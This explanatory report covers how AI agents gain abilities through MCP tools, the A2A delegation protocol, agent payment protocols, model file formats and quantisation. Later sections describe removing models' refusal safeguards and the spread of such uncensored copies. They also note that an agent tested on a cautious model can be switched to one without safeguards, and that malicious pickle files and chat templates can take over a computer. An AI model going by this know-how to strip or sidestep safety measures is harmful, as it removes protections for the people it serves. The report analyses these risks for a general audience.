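The number of available tools grew 36-fold in just over a year, but the range of actions a typical agent can take surely grew less. An agent can use only the tools that someone has connected to it, and a second tool for creating calendar events adds nothing for a user who already has one.

Download figures are also an imperfect measure of how often agents use tools. They include servers that someone installed and never used, and they count a server again each time a coding agent reinstalls it on a new virtual machine. Stein treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets agents control a browser, had 21 tools in the version that Bechard and colleagues used, so one download would count as 21 uses even if the agent only ever opened a page. A few popular servers with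 many action tools could therefore raise the share of action tools by a lot.

Another problem would make the rise look too small. Stein recorded the tools of older servers in October 2025, not when they first appeared. If a read-only server gained action tools in the summer, its downloads from the previous winter would still count towards action.

The data miss most private and remote use, including tools that companies build for themselves, servers reached over the internet, and the ready-made connectors in apps like Claude's. Stein checked for bias using Smithery's records, which include some remote servers. Software and IT tools made up 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads in the main dataset. About half of downloads were in the United States, but the location data come from only one package site.

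To check the labels, Stein asked 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning to classify 100 items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Six of them also checked the general-purpose label and agreed with the model 72% of the time, which is not much more than chance would produce. The evidence for the shift towards action is therefore stronger than the evidence for the shift towards general-purpose tools, which was also smaller.

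### What spreads first

Software tools spread first. They make up 67% of published tools, and the servers that mainly offer them account for 90% of downloads. This is unsurprising because most people who can write an MCP server, or are comfortable installing one, are programmers. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools but only about 5% of downloads.

At first, people mainly downloaded tools for reading and reasoning. Tools for changing things in particular software came next, followed by tools for controlling browsers and computers, which accounted for most of the later growth in tools that act. Servers that can act made up 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers. Stein worries that agents are taking more of their consequential actions on the open web, where there are fewer controls than in a narrow connection to a single service.

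Most action tools relate to jobs with moderate consequences, such as administering computer systems. Even in high-stakes jobs, the available tools tend to handle the less risky parts. Medical servers, for instance, may process images but not authorise prescriptions. Finance is the exception, with many more action tools than expected given its stakes. Some can trade or transfer cryptocurrency, and mistakes in doing so are hard to reverse.

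Abilities spread quickly through MCP partly because much of the work already existed. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites engineering work showing that developers can turn an ordinary web API into an MCP server with very little effort and without changing the underlying service. This favours services that already have a good API, so the first abilities to spread are often ones that an agent with a command line could have reached anyway.

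AI agents have very likely made small connectors even faster to build, since they are good at this kind of work. Stein looked for traces of AI assistance in each project's first month, such as configuration files for coding agents or labels naming an AI as co-author. The share of servers with such traces rose from 6% to 62%, and Claude Code accounted for 69% of the servers that had them. The method misses code that programmers copied from a chat window, so part of the rise may reflect programmers switching from chatbots to coding agents, which leave more evidence.

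MCP may have greatly shortened the wait for new tools for programmers but done much less for everyone else. People who couldn't install the unofficial Google Calendar tool had to wait about four more months for Anthropic's built-in version, or eight for OpenAI's. Each company first had to decide that the feature was ready, design a login screen and accept responsibility for when it went wrong.

In the public data, official servers from businesses such as Stripe and GitHub offer 8,469 tools, under 5% of the total, but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A hobbyist can publish a tool within days, but most people seem to prefer one from a company they know.

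### Did MCP cause any of this?

Better models could explain much of the shift from reading to acting, because an agent needs to be fairly capable before it's worth giving it control of a browser. They could also explain why more people wanted agents and so downloaded more tools.

Browser tools contributed most to the growth in action, yet MCP seems least essential for them. Alier Forment and colleagues point out that Playwright has a command-line program with largely the same functions as its MCP server. Without the server, the people who downloaded it might have used that program instead. In that case, MCP's popularity would reflect which packaging developers preferred rather than how much it added to what their agents could do.

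A better test would follow people who kept using the same model before and after a service published an MCP server. If their agents then used that service much more, but used similar services without a server no more than before, the server would be the likely cause. If use of every service jumped whenever a new model came out, the new model would be the likely cause. Neither Stein's data nor any of the experiments above can distinguish these causes, because the download data doesn't include which model the agent used and the experiments don't track adoption over time.

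For now, the case that MCP makes agents more capable is strongest for agents in chat apps and other products without a command line, since MCP is one of the few ways for outsiders to add actions to them. The case is weak for coding agents, which do well without MCP and account for most of the available data. MCP has plausibly sped up the building of connectors, but nobody knows how quickly the same connectors would have appeared without a shared format.

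### An action space that grows after release

Whatever role MCP played, the range of actions an agent can take can grow after its model is released. Suppose a safety team tested a model in January 2025, when 47 public servers had payment tools. By February 2026 there were 1,578, and the unchanged model could have moved money in ways that no tester had tried.

Testers could reduce this problem by giving the model a browser and a command line from the start, since these cover many of the actions that later tools will offer. But they wouldn't cover a bank login that the agent might receive later, or a tool for a machine that wasn't connected to the internet during the tests. Clearer tools can also turn an action the model usually got wrong into one it usually gets right. So it makes sense to repeat some tests when an agent gains important new tools, and not only when it gets a new model.

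Stein suggests that governments monitor public tools as an early warning, and tested this in a project with the Bank of England. That project produced the count of payment servers and showed a trend towards tools that let agents pay in cryptocurrency. Regulators could then investigate the trend through interviews or requests for data on actual use. The method is appealing because anyone can see a public tool before it has many users, while companies' usage records are mostly private.

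Tracking published tools works best when the tools are narrow. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but a tool that clicks on web pages could be used for shopping, research or fraud. As more people use general-purpose tools, it will be harder to tell from a list of tools what agents are doing. Stein proposes also tracking published skills and AGENTS.md files, because these describe what people use a browser or a command line for. That would help only as long as people publish them. If agents start to write their own tools as needed, there may be nothing in a public registry to count.

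## How do agents find, instruct and pay one another?

MCP connects an agent to tools, which usually do one job and return a result. Another agent is harder to work with because it might take hours, ask questions halfway through or turn the job down. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing work to other agents. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the protocol standardises four things: a card that describes an agent, the task one agent gives another, the messages they exchange about it, and the results, which A2A calls artifacts.

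An agent that sends a task to another agent can't see that agent's model, tools, memory or plan, so a company can offer an agent to its competitors without revealing how it works. But Xiong and colleagues point out that this secrecy makes it harder to debug failures and to work out who is liable for them.

### Finding a booking agent

Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to book a return flight from Dublin to Lisbon. The travel agent can't buy tickets, so it needs an agent that can. An invented ticket seller might publish this Agent Card, shortened here:

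```json
{"name": "Example Flights booking agent",
 "supportedInterfaces": [{
   "url": "...",
   "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
   "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "securitySchemes": {"oauth": {...}},
 "skills": [{
   "id": "book-flight",
   "name": "Book a flight",
   "description": "Finds, holds and buys airline tickets",
   "tags": ["travel", "flights"]}],
 "signatures": [{...}]}
```

The card lists the agent's address, skills and login methods. The seller puts it at a fixed path on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, where any agent that knows the domain can fetch it. An agent that doesn't know the domain needs a catalogue, unless a developer has already entered the address in that agent's settings. A2A has no standard catalogue.

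A2A also has no shared vocabulary for skills. Two sellers might both offer `book-flight`, though one buys tickets and the other only reserves seats, and the travel agent's model has to work out the difference from their descriptions. A2A is therefore most useful once an agent knows which other agent to ask.

The seller can sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare stresses that the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

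To log in, the travel agent gets credentials separately, for example through OAuth, and attaches them to each request. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference to the protocol, shows that each skill can have its own security requirements, so the seller could let many agents search for fares but allow only a few to buy.

### Hiring the booking agent

The user wants to leave on 14 January and return on the 17th. The ticket must be refundable and cost no more than €300, and the travel agent must ask before buying. The travel agent puts this in a message to the booking agent, which opens a task and gives it an ID.

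A task starts as "submitted" and then moves to "working". It can pause if the booking agent needs authorisation or more input. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. By default, the travel agent's call returns only when the task ends or pauses. For a long job, the travel agent can ask for an immediate reply and check back later, keep a connection open for updates, or supply an address for notifications.

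The booking agent now uses MCP to call `search_flights` on an airline's server and finds two suitable fares, one of which doesn't include a suitcase. It pauses the task to ask about luggage. The travel agent passes the question to the user and sends back the answer with the task ID, so that the booking agent can continue where it stopped.

Next, the booking agent calls `hold_seat` for a refundable fare of €284. It needs permission to buy, so it pauses the task again, this time in the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, with a message explaining why. The travel agent asks the user for permission. If the travel agent were working for another agent, it could pause its own task in the same way and pass the request up the chain until it reached a person.

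The user agrees, and the booking agent calls `buy_ticket`. It attaches the itinerary to the task as an artifact and marks the task completed. The travel agent can now buy airline tickets without a new model or an airline tool of its own, but it can observe only the messages, the task states and the itinerary.

### Where the user's limits can get lost

The €300 limit has to survive two handovers. In the first, the travel agent writes it as a sentence in an A2A message:

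```json
{"message": {
  "messageId": "msg-1",
  "parts": [{"text": "Return flight, Dublin to Lisbon, 14 to 17 January. Refundable, 300 euros at most. Ask before buying."}]}}
```

In the second, the booking agent asks the airline's MCP server to sell it a ticket:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "buy_ticket",
   "arguments": {"fare_id": "LIS-204"}}}
```

The second message doesn't contain the limit. MCP doesn't require a field for it, and the developer of this tool didn't add one. If the booking agent misreads the first message and buys a €340 ticket, the airline's server can't detect the mistake. The limit could also be lost earlier, if the travel agent shortened the request to "a cheap return to Lisbon". A2A lets agents send structured data as well as text, but it defines no standard fields for a budget or a refund condition.

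The two protocols also give security software different things to check. An MCP call names the tool, so a company can block `buy_ticket`. An A2A request doesn't name an operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out, and the receiving agent infers the job from the text. A filter between the two agents would have to interpret that text to tell a request to compare fares from a request to buy one. AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, has an interest in drawing attention to this gap because it offers an identity system for agents, but A2A's own specification supports the point.

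A2A is also vague about approvals. It specifies how an agent asks for permission, but not what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Suppose the €284 fare sells out just after the user says yes, and the next one costs €310. Under the current draft, pausing for authorisation doesn't in itself permit anything, and an agent can't assume that a credential it received during one pause covers later messages. The developers or the issuer of the credential must decide whether the user's "yes" covers the €310 ticket.

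Credentials can also leak along a chain of agents. If the user's airline login is sent in A2A messages, every agent that passes it on can read it, so A2A recommends sending it directly to the agent that needs it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent using both protocols has to reconcile two models of trust, and that attackers could exploit the mismatch.

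Careful developers can fix much of this. The airline could add a `max_price` field to `buy_ticket` and refuse any sale above it. AGNTCY sketches an A2A extension in which the sender names the operation it wants. Under the extension's rule, naming an operation can only narrow what the receiver may do. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

### From two protocols to one

A2A already had a rival when Google released it in April 2025. IBM Research had launched the Agent Communication Protocol in March for BeeAI, its open-source agent platform, and had given both to the Linux Foundation the same month. On 23 June, the Linux Foundation (2025) announced that it would host A2A as well.

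The two teams announced a merger on 29 August. IBM's team would wind down active development of its own protocol and contribute its technology to A2A (Blair and Segal, 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*). IBM also took a seat on A2A's steering committee. The merger came more than three months before the AAIF existed, although Xiong and colleagues credit the AAIF with this consolidation.

A2A's first stable version, 1.0, followed on 12 March 2026. It broke compatibility with software written for version 0.3, and the official JavaScript toolkit didn't fully support it until July. A2A then moved to the AAIF. The foundation announced the move on 17 August, the same day Axios published *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), though some secondary accounts date the move to 20 August.

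The Agent Network Protocol identifies agents with decentralised identifiers, a web standard in which an agent's ID points to a document containing its public keys. Another agent can check a signed message against those keys without both companies having to register with the same login provider. A2A instead relies mainly on web domains and existing login systems, which suits companies that already manage accounts this way but makes dealing with many unfamiliar parties laborious. AGNTCY's system narrows the gap between the two approaches, because it can add decentralised identifiers to A2A agents. Both approaches can establish an agent's identity, but not whether it is honest or good at its job.

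### Who agreed to the payment, and who pays for mistakes?

Payment protocols preserve the user's budget limit better than A2A does alone. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. The agent checks the stock through MCP and asks suppliers' agents for quotes through A2A. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) then structures the checkout, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries proof that somebody authorised the purchase.

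AP2 calls this proof a mandate. In Google's original design, a user who is present signs the final basket, including the price. A user who will be away signs instructions in advance, which can include a maximum price, an expiry time and a requirement that the item be refundable. A2A messages can carry the signed mandate along with the checkout data. The seller can then check the purchase against the €300 limit, even if the agents in between have garbled the user's request.

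OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, starting with purchases inside ChatGPT. When the user confirms an order in the chat app, the app gives the seller a payment token. The token works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

Coinbase's x402 protocol is designed to let software pay for each request it makes. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went almost unused for decades. An agent requests some data, and the server replies with this code and a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and repeats the request. This makes it practical to charge a cent for a single lookup, which card fees would rule out.

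| Protocol | What shows consent | What happens after a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's signed mandate | The payment method's usual rules apply, with the mandate as evidence |
| UCP | The seller's checkout, or an AP2 mandate | The seller remains responsible for the sale |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The user's confirmation and a limited payment token | The seller handles refunds and disputes |
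| x402 | A signature from a cryptocurrency wallet | The payer usually bears the loss unless the seller gives a refund |

None of these protocols settles liability by itself. Liability depends mostly on card rules, contracts and consumer law, which mostly date from before agents could shop. A signed mandate proves what the user allowed, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted. If the booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket for €290 and the mandate required a refundable one, the mandate is strong evidence for the user. If the mandate only set a €300 maximum, the purchase complied with it, and the user may well have to accept the loss.

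With x402, the signature may not show that a person agreed to the payment. An agent's software often holds the key to the wallet, so the signature shows only that something with access to the key approved the transfer. These payments have no card-style chargebacks. The main protection is to keep only a small amount in the wallet or limit what the software can spend.

There is little good evidence on how much agents use any of the four. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 60 payment and finance organisations support AP2, but a company can support a protocol without processing any payments through it. Anyone can count x402 payments because they appear on public blockchains, but a raw count includes tests and people paying themselves as well as purchases. Stein's count of 1,578 MCP servers with payment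 tools shows that developers have built ways for agents to pay, but it doesn't measure how often agents use them.

### Could connected agents add up to general intelligence?

If agents can hire and pay one another, a group of them might achieve things that none could achieve alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task humans routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents that each fall short of AGI.

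Their argument starts from the uneven skills of individual agents. One agent may reason well but lack access to company filings, while another can read filings but can't run code. Specialised agents also persist because a company won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper one is good enough. If agents can pass each task to whichever one does it best, the group can cover a wider range of work than any one agent could. With enough agents with different skills, the group's abilities might eventually become general.

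Protocols let agents discover and combine one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that the spread of standards like MCP and A2A may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. The network of agents will remain sparse if connecting them stays difficult, but it could grow faster than the safety measures around it if standards make connecting them very easy. A better coordinating agent could also produce a sudden jump in capability, which people might not notice because developers usually test one system at a time.

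The paper illustrates this with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses them with code. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group has a capability that no member has. But a single agent with all of these tools could probably write the report. If so, the agents lacked tools rather than intelligence, and MCP could have supplied those without any delegation.

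The paper proposes that patchwork AGI exists when a network routinely solves tasks, across many fields, that no individual member can solve. This standard is too low if the members lack tools that anyone could have given them. A fairer test would compare the network with the best single agent, giving both the same tools and budget. The paper reports no such experiment.

Individual agents have also improved since the paper came out. The paper cites evidence that most models could handle only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours, but that figure is now out of date. As one model becomes good at more things, developers have less need to combine the skills of many. Large teams of agents could still do more work in parallel, but a company doesn't need A2A to run a thousand copies of its own model.

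The argument is stronger for access that no single company can get. An airline may let only its own agent change bookings, and a hospital might do the same with patient records. Agents that cooperate across such boundaries could do things together that none of them could do alone, however intelligent. That supports the claim that protocols expand what agents can do, but it is far from evidence that general intelligence will emerge from the network.

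### How much do agents use A2A?

A patchwork would need dense connections between agents from different organisations, but there is little public evidence of these so far. The best-documented uses of A2A are narrower. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant in its phones' operating system, to agents inside apps. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an assistant can start a WeChat message or video call through such a connection. The foundation also reports use in finance and supply chains, but doesn't say how many tasks agents exchange.

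Other figures measure interest in A2A more than its use. About 50 organisations supported it at launch, and more than 150 did a year later. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have added it to their cloud platforms, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page lists 1,289 contributors.

*MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that by December 2025, Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's two main programming toolkits. Automated systems account for some of those downloads, and download counts aren't comparable with a list of A2A's supporters. Still, the available evidence suggests that MCP is much more widely used than A2A. A2A may be used more than it appears, because companies can run A2A agents privately and there is no central catalogue of them.

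MCP was also easier to adopt early on, because a programmer can connect one application to one tool and benefit right away, whereas A2A is useful only when there is another agent worth delegating to. Even then, A2A may not be necessary for simple jobs. Jones and Blount acknowledge that a developer could offer a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool, so the travel agent might have bought its ticket by calling `book_flight`, without needing any indication that another agent was doing the work.

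## How do model file formats and common interfaces spread models?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. To connect such a model to a calendar through MCP, a person first needs a program that can load it on hardware they can afford. The model's file format affects how easy it is to load. A common programming interface then lets existing products use the model with few changes.

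Most people who share open-weight models use the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. Wu, Yang and colleagues counted 2.67 million public model repositories there in February 2026 (*Learning From the Best*, 2026).

### What a model file has to hold

A program needs several things to run a chat model. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers produced by training, and they take up nearly all the space. The architecture specifies how to arrange those numbers into layers and what to calculate with them. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each token a number. If the program used another model's tokenizer, the model would receive the wrong numbers and produce nonsense.

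The fourth is the chat template. During training, conversations contain special markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the model's reply ends. Each developer chooses its own markers, and a program uses the template to turn a list of messages into text with the right ones. With the wrong template, a model may still reply, but often badly, or it may write tool calls that the program can't recognise. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, some programs could load them on the first day but mishandled their tool calls, so those programs weren't yet much use for running agents with the models.

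A developer can put all this in one file or several. A model in the safetensors format usually comes with many small extra files, while GGUF keeps everything in one, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains. One file is much easier for someone who has never written Python.

### Four formats and who governs them

| Format | First released | What it stores | Who governs it now |
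|---|---|---|---|
| pickle | 1990s | Almost any Python object, with instructions for rebuilding it | The Python project |
| ONNX | 2017 | Weights and the full sequence of calculations | LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation |
| safetensors | September 2022 | Weights and a short description of them | The PyTorch Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation |
| GGUF | August 2023 | Weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings | The developers of llama.cpp, now at Hugging Face |

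Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects. It became a common format for models because PyTorch, the most popular software for training them, used it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why loading a pickle file can be dangerous. The file is a series of instructions that can call almost any Python function, so an attacker can add a command that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Researchers have found files on the Hub that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

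Safetensors has no place for such instructions. The file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. Programs can read them from the disk without making an extra copy, which speeds up loading.

Facebook and Microsoft created ONNX, which stores a model's full sequence of calculations, called the computation graph, so that another framework can run the model without its original code. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) followed 1,032 older repositories on the Hub and found that ONNX use revived briefly in 2022 and then declined. They list ONNX among the formats that can carry malicious code. Kellas and colleagues agree that attackers could abuse some of ONNX's operations in specific settings, but they know of no real attacks.

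GGUF comes from llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 to run a model on a MacBook, and wrote that it "was hacked in an evening" (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). A GGUF file names the model's architecture but, unlike an ONNX file, does not describe its calculations, so someone has to add code for each new architecture before llama.cpp can run the model.

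Governance of the two newer formats has changed this year. The safetensors trademark and code repository moved to the Linux Foundation in April, though Hugging Face says its two core maintainers still lead the project day to day. GGUF's developers joined Hugging Face in February. Hugging Face therefore employs the lead developers of both formats and runs the main site for sharing models. Both projects are open source, so other people can still copy the code and continue developing it without the company.

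Small maintenance decisions can matter as much as formal control. The official Python package for GGUF went without a release from June 2025 to February 2026, so other programs couldn't easily support a newer way of compressing weights. The maintainers published an update after a user asked for one, as the user recounts in *Gguf pypi release version 0.18.0 (27 feb)* (2026).

### How quantisation makes models smaller

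Developers usually release weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. No consumer graphics card has that much memory.

Quantisation stores the weights less precisely. One simple GGUF method divides them into blocks of 32. Each weight gets one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits, and each block gets a 16-bit number called the scale, which sets the distance between levels. The average is (32 × 4 + 16) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. The same model then takes up 70 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 39 GB, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop.

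Quantization rounds the model's weights. If the scale is 0.1, the file stores a weight of 0.23 as 2, and the program reads it back as 0.2. One such error hardly matters, but the model has billions of them. Better methods keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision, or run sample text through the model to find out which weights matter most. For this reason, Sagrista's *GGUF quantization guide* warns against judging quality by the number of bits. A well-designed 4-bit version can do better than a crude 5-bit one.

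The loss is usually very small at 8 bits, modest at 4 and much larger below 3, and it tends to be worse for small models. *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for psychological counselling, estimates that a model keeps over 90% of its task performance at 4 bits and needs about 70% less storage. Losing nearly 10% would be a lot for an agent, because errors add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks. At 98% per step, it finishes 36%.

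Quantisation also makes models faster. In *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce* (2025), a 4-bit GGUF model produced 47.9 tokens per second on a laptop processor, compared with 2.6 for the 16-bit version, and used over 90% less memory. Storing the weights in about 4 bits would save only around 70%, so some of the improvement probably came from llama.cpp's efficient code rather than from quantisation.

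### One conversion for many programs

*Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) describes a common process in which developers distribute models as safetensors and people who want to run them locally convert them to GGUF.

Converting a large model means downloading well over 100 GB, compressing it, testing the result and uploading it again. With a common format, one volunteer can do this for everyone. Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and llamafile, all popular programs for running models at home, load GGUF files, according to the engineering reference site VIPS. If each program had its own format, volunteers would have to convert each model four times, and less popular models might never be converted for some of the programs.

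Shared software is also partly responsible, though, because most of these programs rely on llama.cpp or its underlying library. If that code doesn't support a model's new architecture, the model's GGUF file won't run in any of them.

Conversions can appear within two days of a model's release. Tencent released Hy3, a model with 299 billion parameters, on 2 July 2026. About 30 hours later, a volunteer posted the first GGUF versions, using a modified copy of llama.cpp because the official one couldn't run the model yet. The smallest version was 62 GB, compared with roughly 600 GB for the model at 16 bits. Official GGUF versions followed within eleven days, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026).

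That is only one case, and famous models attract volunteers faster than obscure ones. A similar pattern holds for vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once. In a forum thread titled *RunBot's math-to-text on NVIDIA NeMo Framework AutoModel*, a commenter says that people can usually run and quantise major models in vLLM on release day or within a few days. The commenter credits Hugging Face's shared model format and work with the developers before release.

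### How OpenAI's interface made models interchangeable

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to programmers in March 2023 through an interface called Chat Completions. A program sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each labelled with who wrote it, and receives a reply in a fixed structure. Many products soon included code to send these requests.

Many other companies, including DeepSeek and Google, accept the same requests, as do the programs llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM. Developers can therefore often try a different model by changing only the server's address, the access key and the model's name, instead of writing new code. The server applies the model's chat template, so the developer doesn't need to know which markers the template uses.

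However, nobody had agreed which parts of OpenAI's interface the others should copy. A server might ignore an unsupported setting without returning an error. Servers also differ in how they report a model's reasoning and how they send a long tool request in pieces. A prompt that works well with one model can also work badly with another, which no interface can fix. Developers therefore still have to test the result when they switch models, even though the switch itself can take only a minute.

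OpenAI then released a second interface, the Responses API, in March 2025. It suits agents better because it can run some tools on OpenAI's servers and keep track of a conversation between requests. This gave imitators a new and more complicated interface to copy.

Open Responses, published in January 2026, is an attempt to specify what providers' interfaces have in common. It defines the kinds of item that a reply can contain, such as text, a tool request or reasoning, and how a server should stream them. It also distinguishes tools that the provider runs from those that the developer's own software runs. Without that distinction, each side might wait for the other to run a tool. Providers can add features under their own names and run a set of tests to check whether they follow the specification. Many products still use Chat Completions, so most servers will probably have to support both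 for years.

A common interface helps safety researchers by letting them run the same test on dozens of models. But it also makes it easy to replace the model inside an agent. Someone could take an agent that its developer tested with a cautious model, change three settings, and run it on a model without safeguards. The request and reply would have the same form, and neither would show what safety training the model had received.

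### How much do people use the converted models?

In May 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, reported 176,000 public GGUF models on the Hub. People added about 5,100 a month from October to February and about 9,200 a month in March and April. These figures measure uploads, not use. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads.

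Downloads are a better guide. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Hub's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Among the most popular models, quantised ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models received over 22% of recent downloads.

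Some repackagers now supply models that other people build on. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth, an account known for quantised builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models, behind Qwen and Google.

Wu and colleagues studied 66,909 established models with at least two likes. Quantised versions made up 14.7% of the most-liked models and 31.1% of the less-liked ones, but their share was almost the same among more-downloaded and less-downloaded models. This is probably because people give their likes to the original model but download whichever copy fits their computer.

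Like downloads of MCP servers, these numbers are an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that they can also be too low, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million users. The report leaves GGUF copies out of its count of derivatives, because including repackaged files would overstate how many new models people had trained.

### Is the format responsible?

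GGUF can't explain sudden jumps in its use. The format was much the same in March 2026 as in February, and Delangue attributes the increase to a wave of new open-weight models. GGUF also wasn't necessary for local AI to become popular. People were already running quantised models with llama.cpp five months before GGUF existed, and several other quantised formats are in use today.

Volunteers need an open licence to share a converted copy of a model, but looser licensing doesn't seem to explain the growth. In data from Longpre and colleagues, models with open-use licences received 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025, while the quantised share grew elevenfold.

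Better models and cheaper hardware are harder to rule out as explanations. The median downloaded model grew only from 326 million to 406 million parameters between 2023 and 2025, and almost any laptop can run a model that small without quantisation. The mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion because some users began to download much larger models. Quantisation matters most for those users, but they wouldn't use it if the models weren't good.

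A fairer test would compare two models of similar quality, size and licence, one that llama.cpp supported at release and one that it supported only a month later. If people ran the first much more during that month, the format and the software around it would probably explain the difference. None of these studies makes that comparison. I would not credit GGUF with creating the demand for local models, but the format has very likely reduced the time and skill needed to meet that demand.

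### Models with their safeguards removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 models modified in this way. The modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

These models have become much more common. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the Hub listed over 6,000 of them made with one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

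10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers more methods and separates originals from copies. It counts 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies between January 2024 and March 2026, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Models without safeguards were only 6% of what one of them published, so a service that converts all kinds of models can spread these along with the rest. Another of the three, which made 11% of the copies, has since disappeared from the Hub. Sites that host models could reduce the supply by acting against a few large accounts, but deleting an original doesn't delete its copies, and anyone who kept the files can upload them again.

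The evidence on how much formats contribute to the spread of uncensored models is mixed. More than half of the 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used GGUF, yet people downloaded the uncompressed versions most. But 10a Labs found that developers published about 30 applications using such models each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before a surge in the number of modified models. This fits the idea that having easy-to-run copies matters more than how many modified models exist, although better small models also came out in the same period. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't depend on the format, because it changes the weights.

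### Did safetensors make sharing models safe?

Safetensors is a good test of safety by design because it removes a danger instead of asking users to watch out for it. It is now the default format on the Hub, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found it in only 6.6% of models released with weights, so whether it has succeeded depends on the measure. The paper's count includes many old and abandoned uploads.

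Kellas and colleagues looked only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, which are more relevant to the risk. In March 2025, two and a half years after safetensors came out, 44.9% of these still contained pickle files, and about 21% contained only pickle files. Downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising, though partly because the whole Hub was growing.

Hugging Face automated much of the switch to safetensors by building a tool that converts a model and sends its owner a request to add the new file. In the older repositories that Casey and colleagues studied, 95.7% of the changes that added safetensors files came from this tool. However, of the requests sent to some 35,000 repositories, 83.5% were still open in August 2024. The share that owners accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

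Security wasn't everyone's reason for switching. One developer told a sceptic that the point was less about precaution and that safetensors files "are loaded much faster". That speed gave even users who didn't care about safety a reason to switch. Some owners had good reasons to hesitate, since a few converted models crashed or performed worse. In 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer also showed that an attacker could hijack the converter, because it had to load the dangerous old file to make the safe new one.

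In the same sample, 98.7% of the repositories that added safetensors also kept their PyTorch files so that older programs would still work. Those files can still harm anyone whose software loads them.

To protect these users, PyTorch changed its default in version 2.6 so that pickle files can call only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they checked contained a file that the new default would reject. Some library developers switched the protection off to keep their models working.

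Even after a complete switch to safetensors, a downloaded model could still come with malicious code. When the format joined the PyTorch Foundation, the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) mentioned helping to "build trusted agentic solutions". Safetensors makes it safer to open a file, but some models come with their own Python code, which a user may have to run to load an unusual architecture. Chat templates are also small programs. In 2024, a popular Python package for running GGUF models was found to execute these templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could take over the computer.

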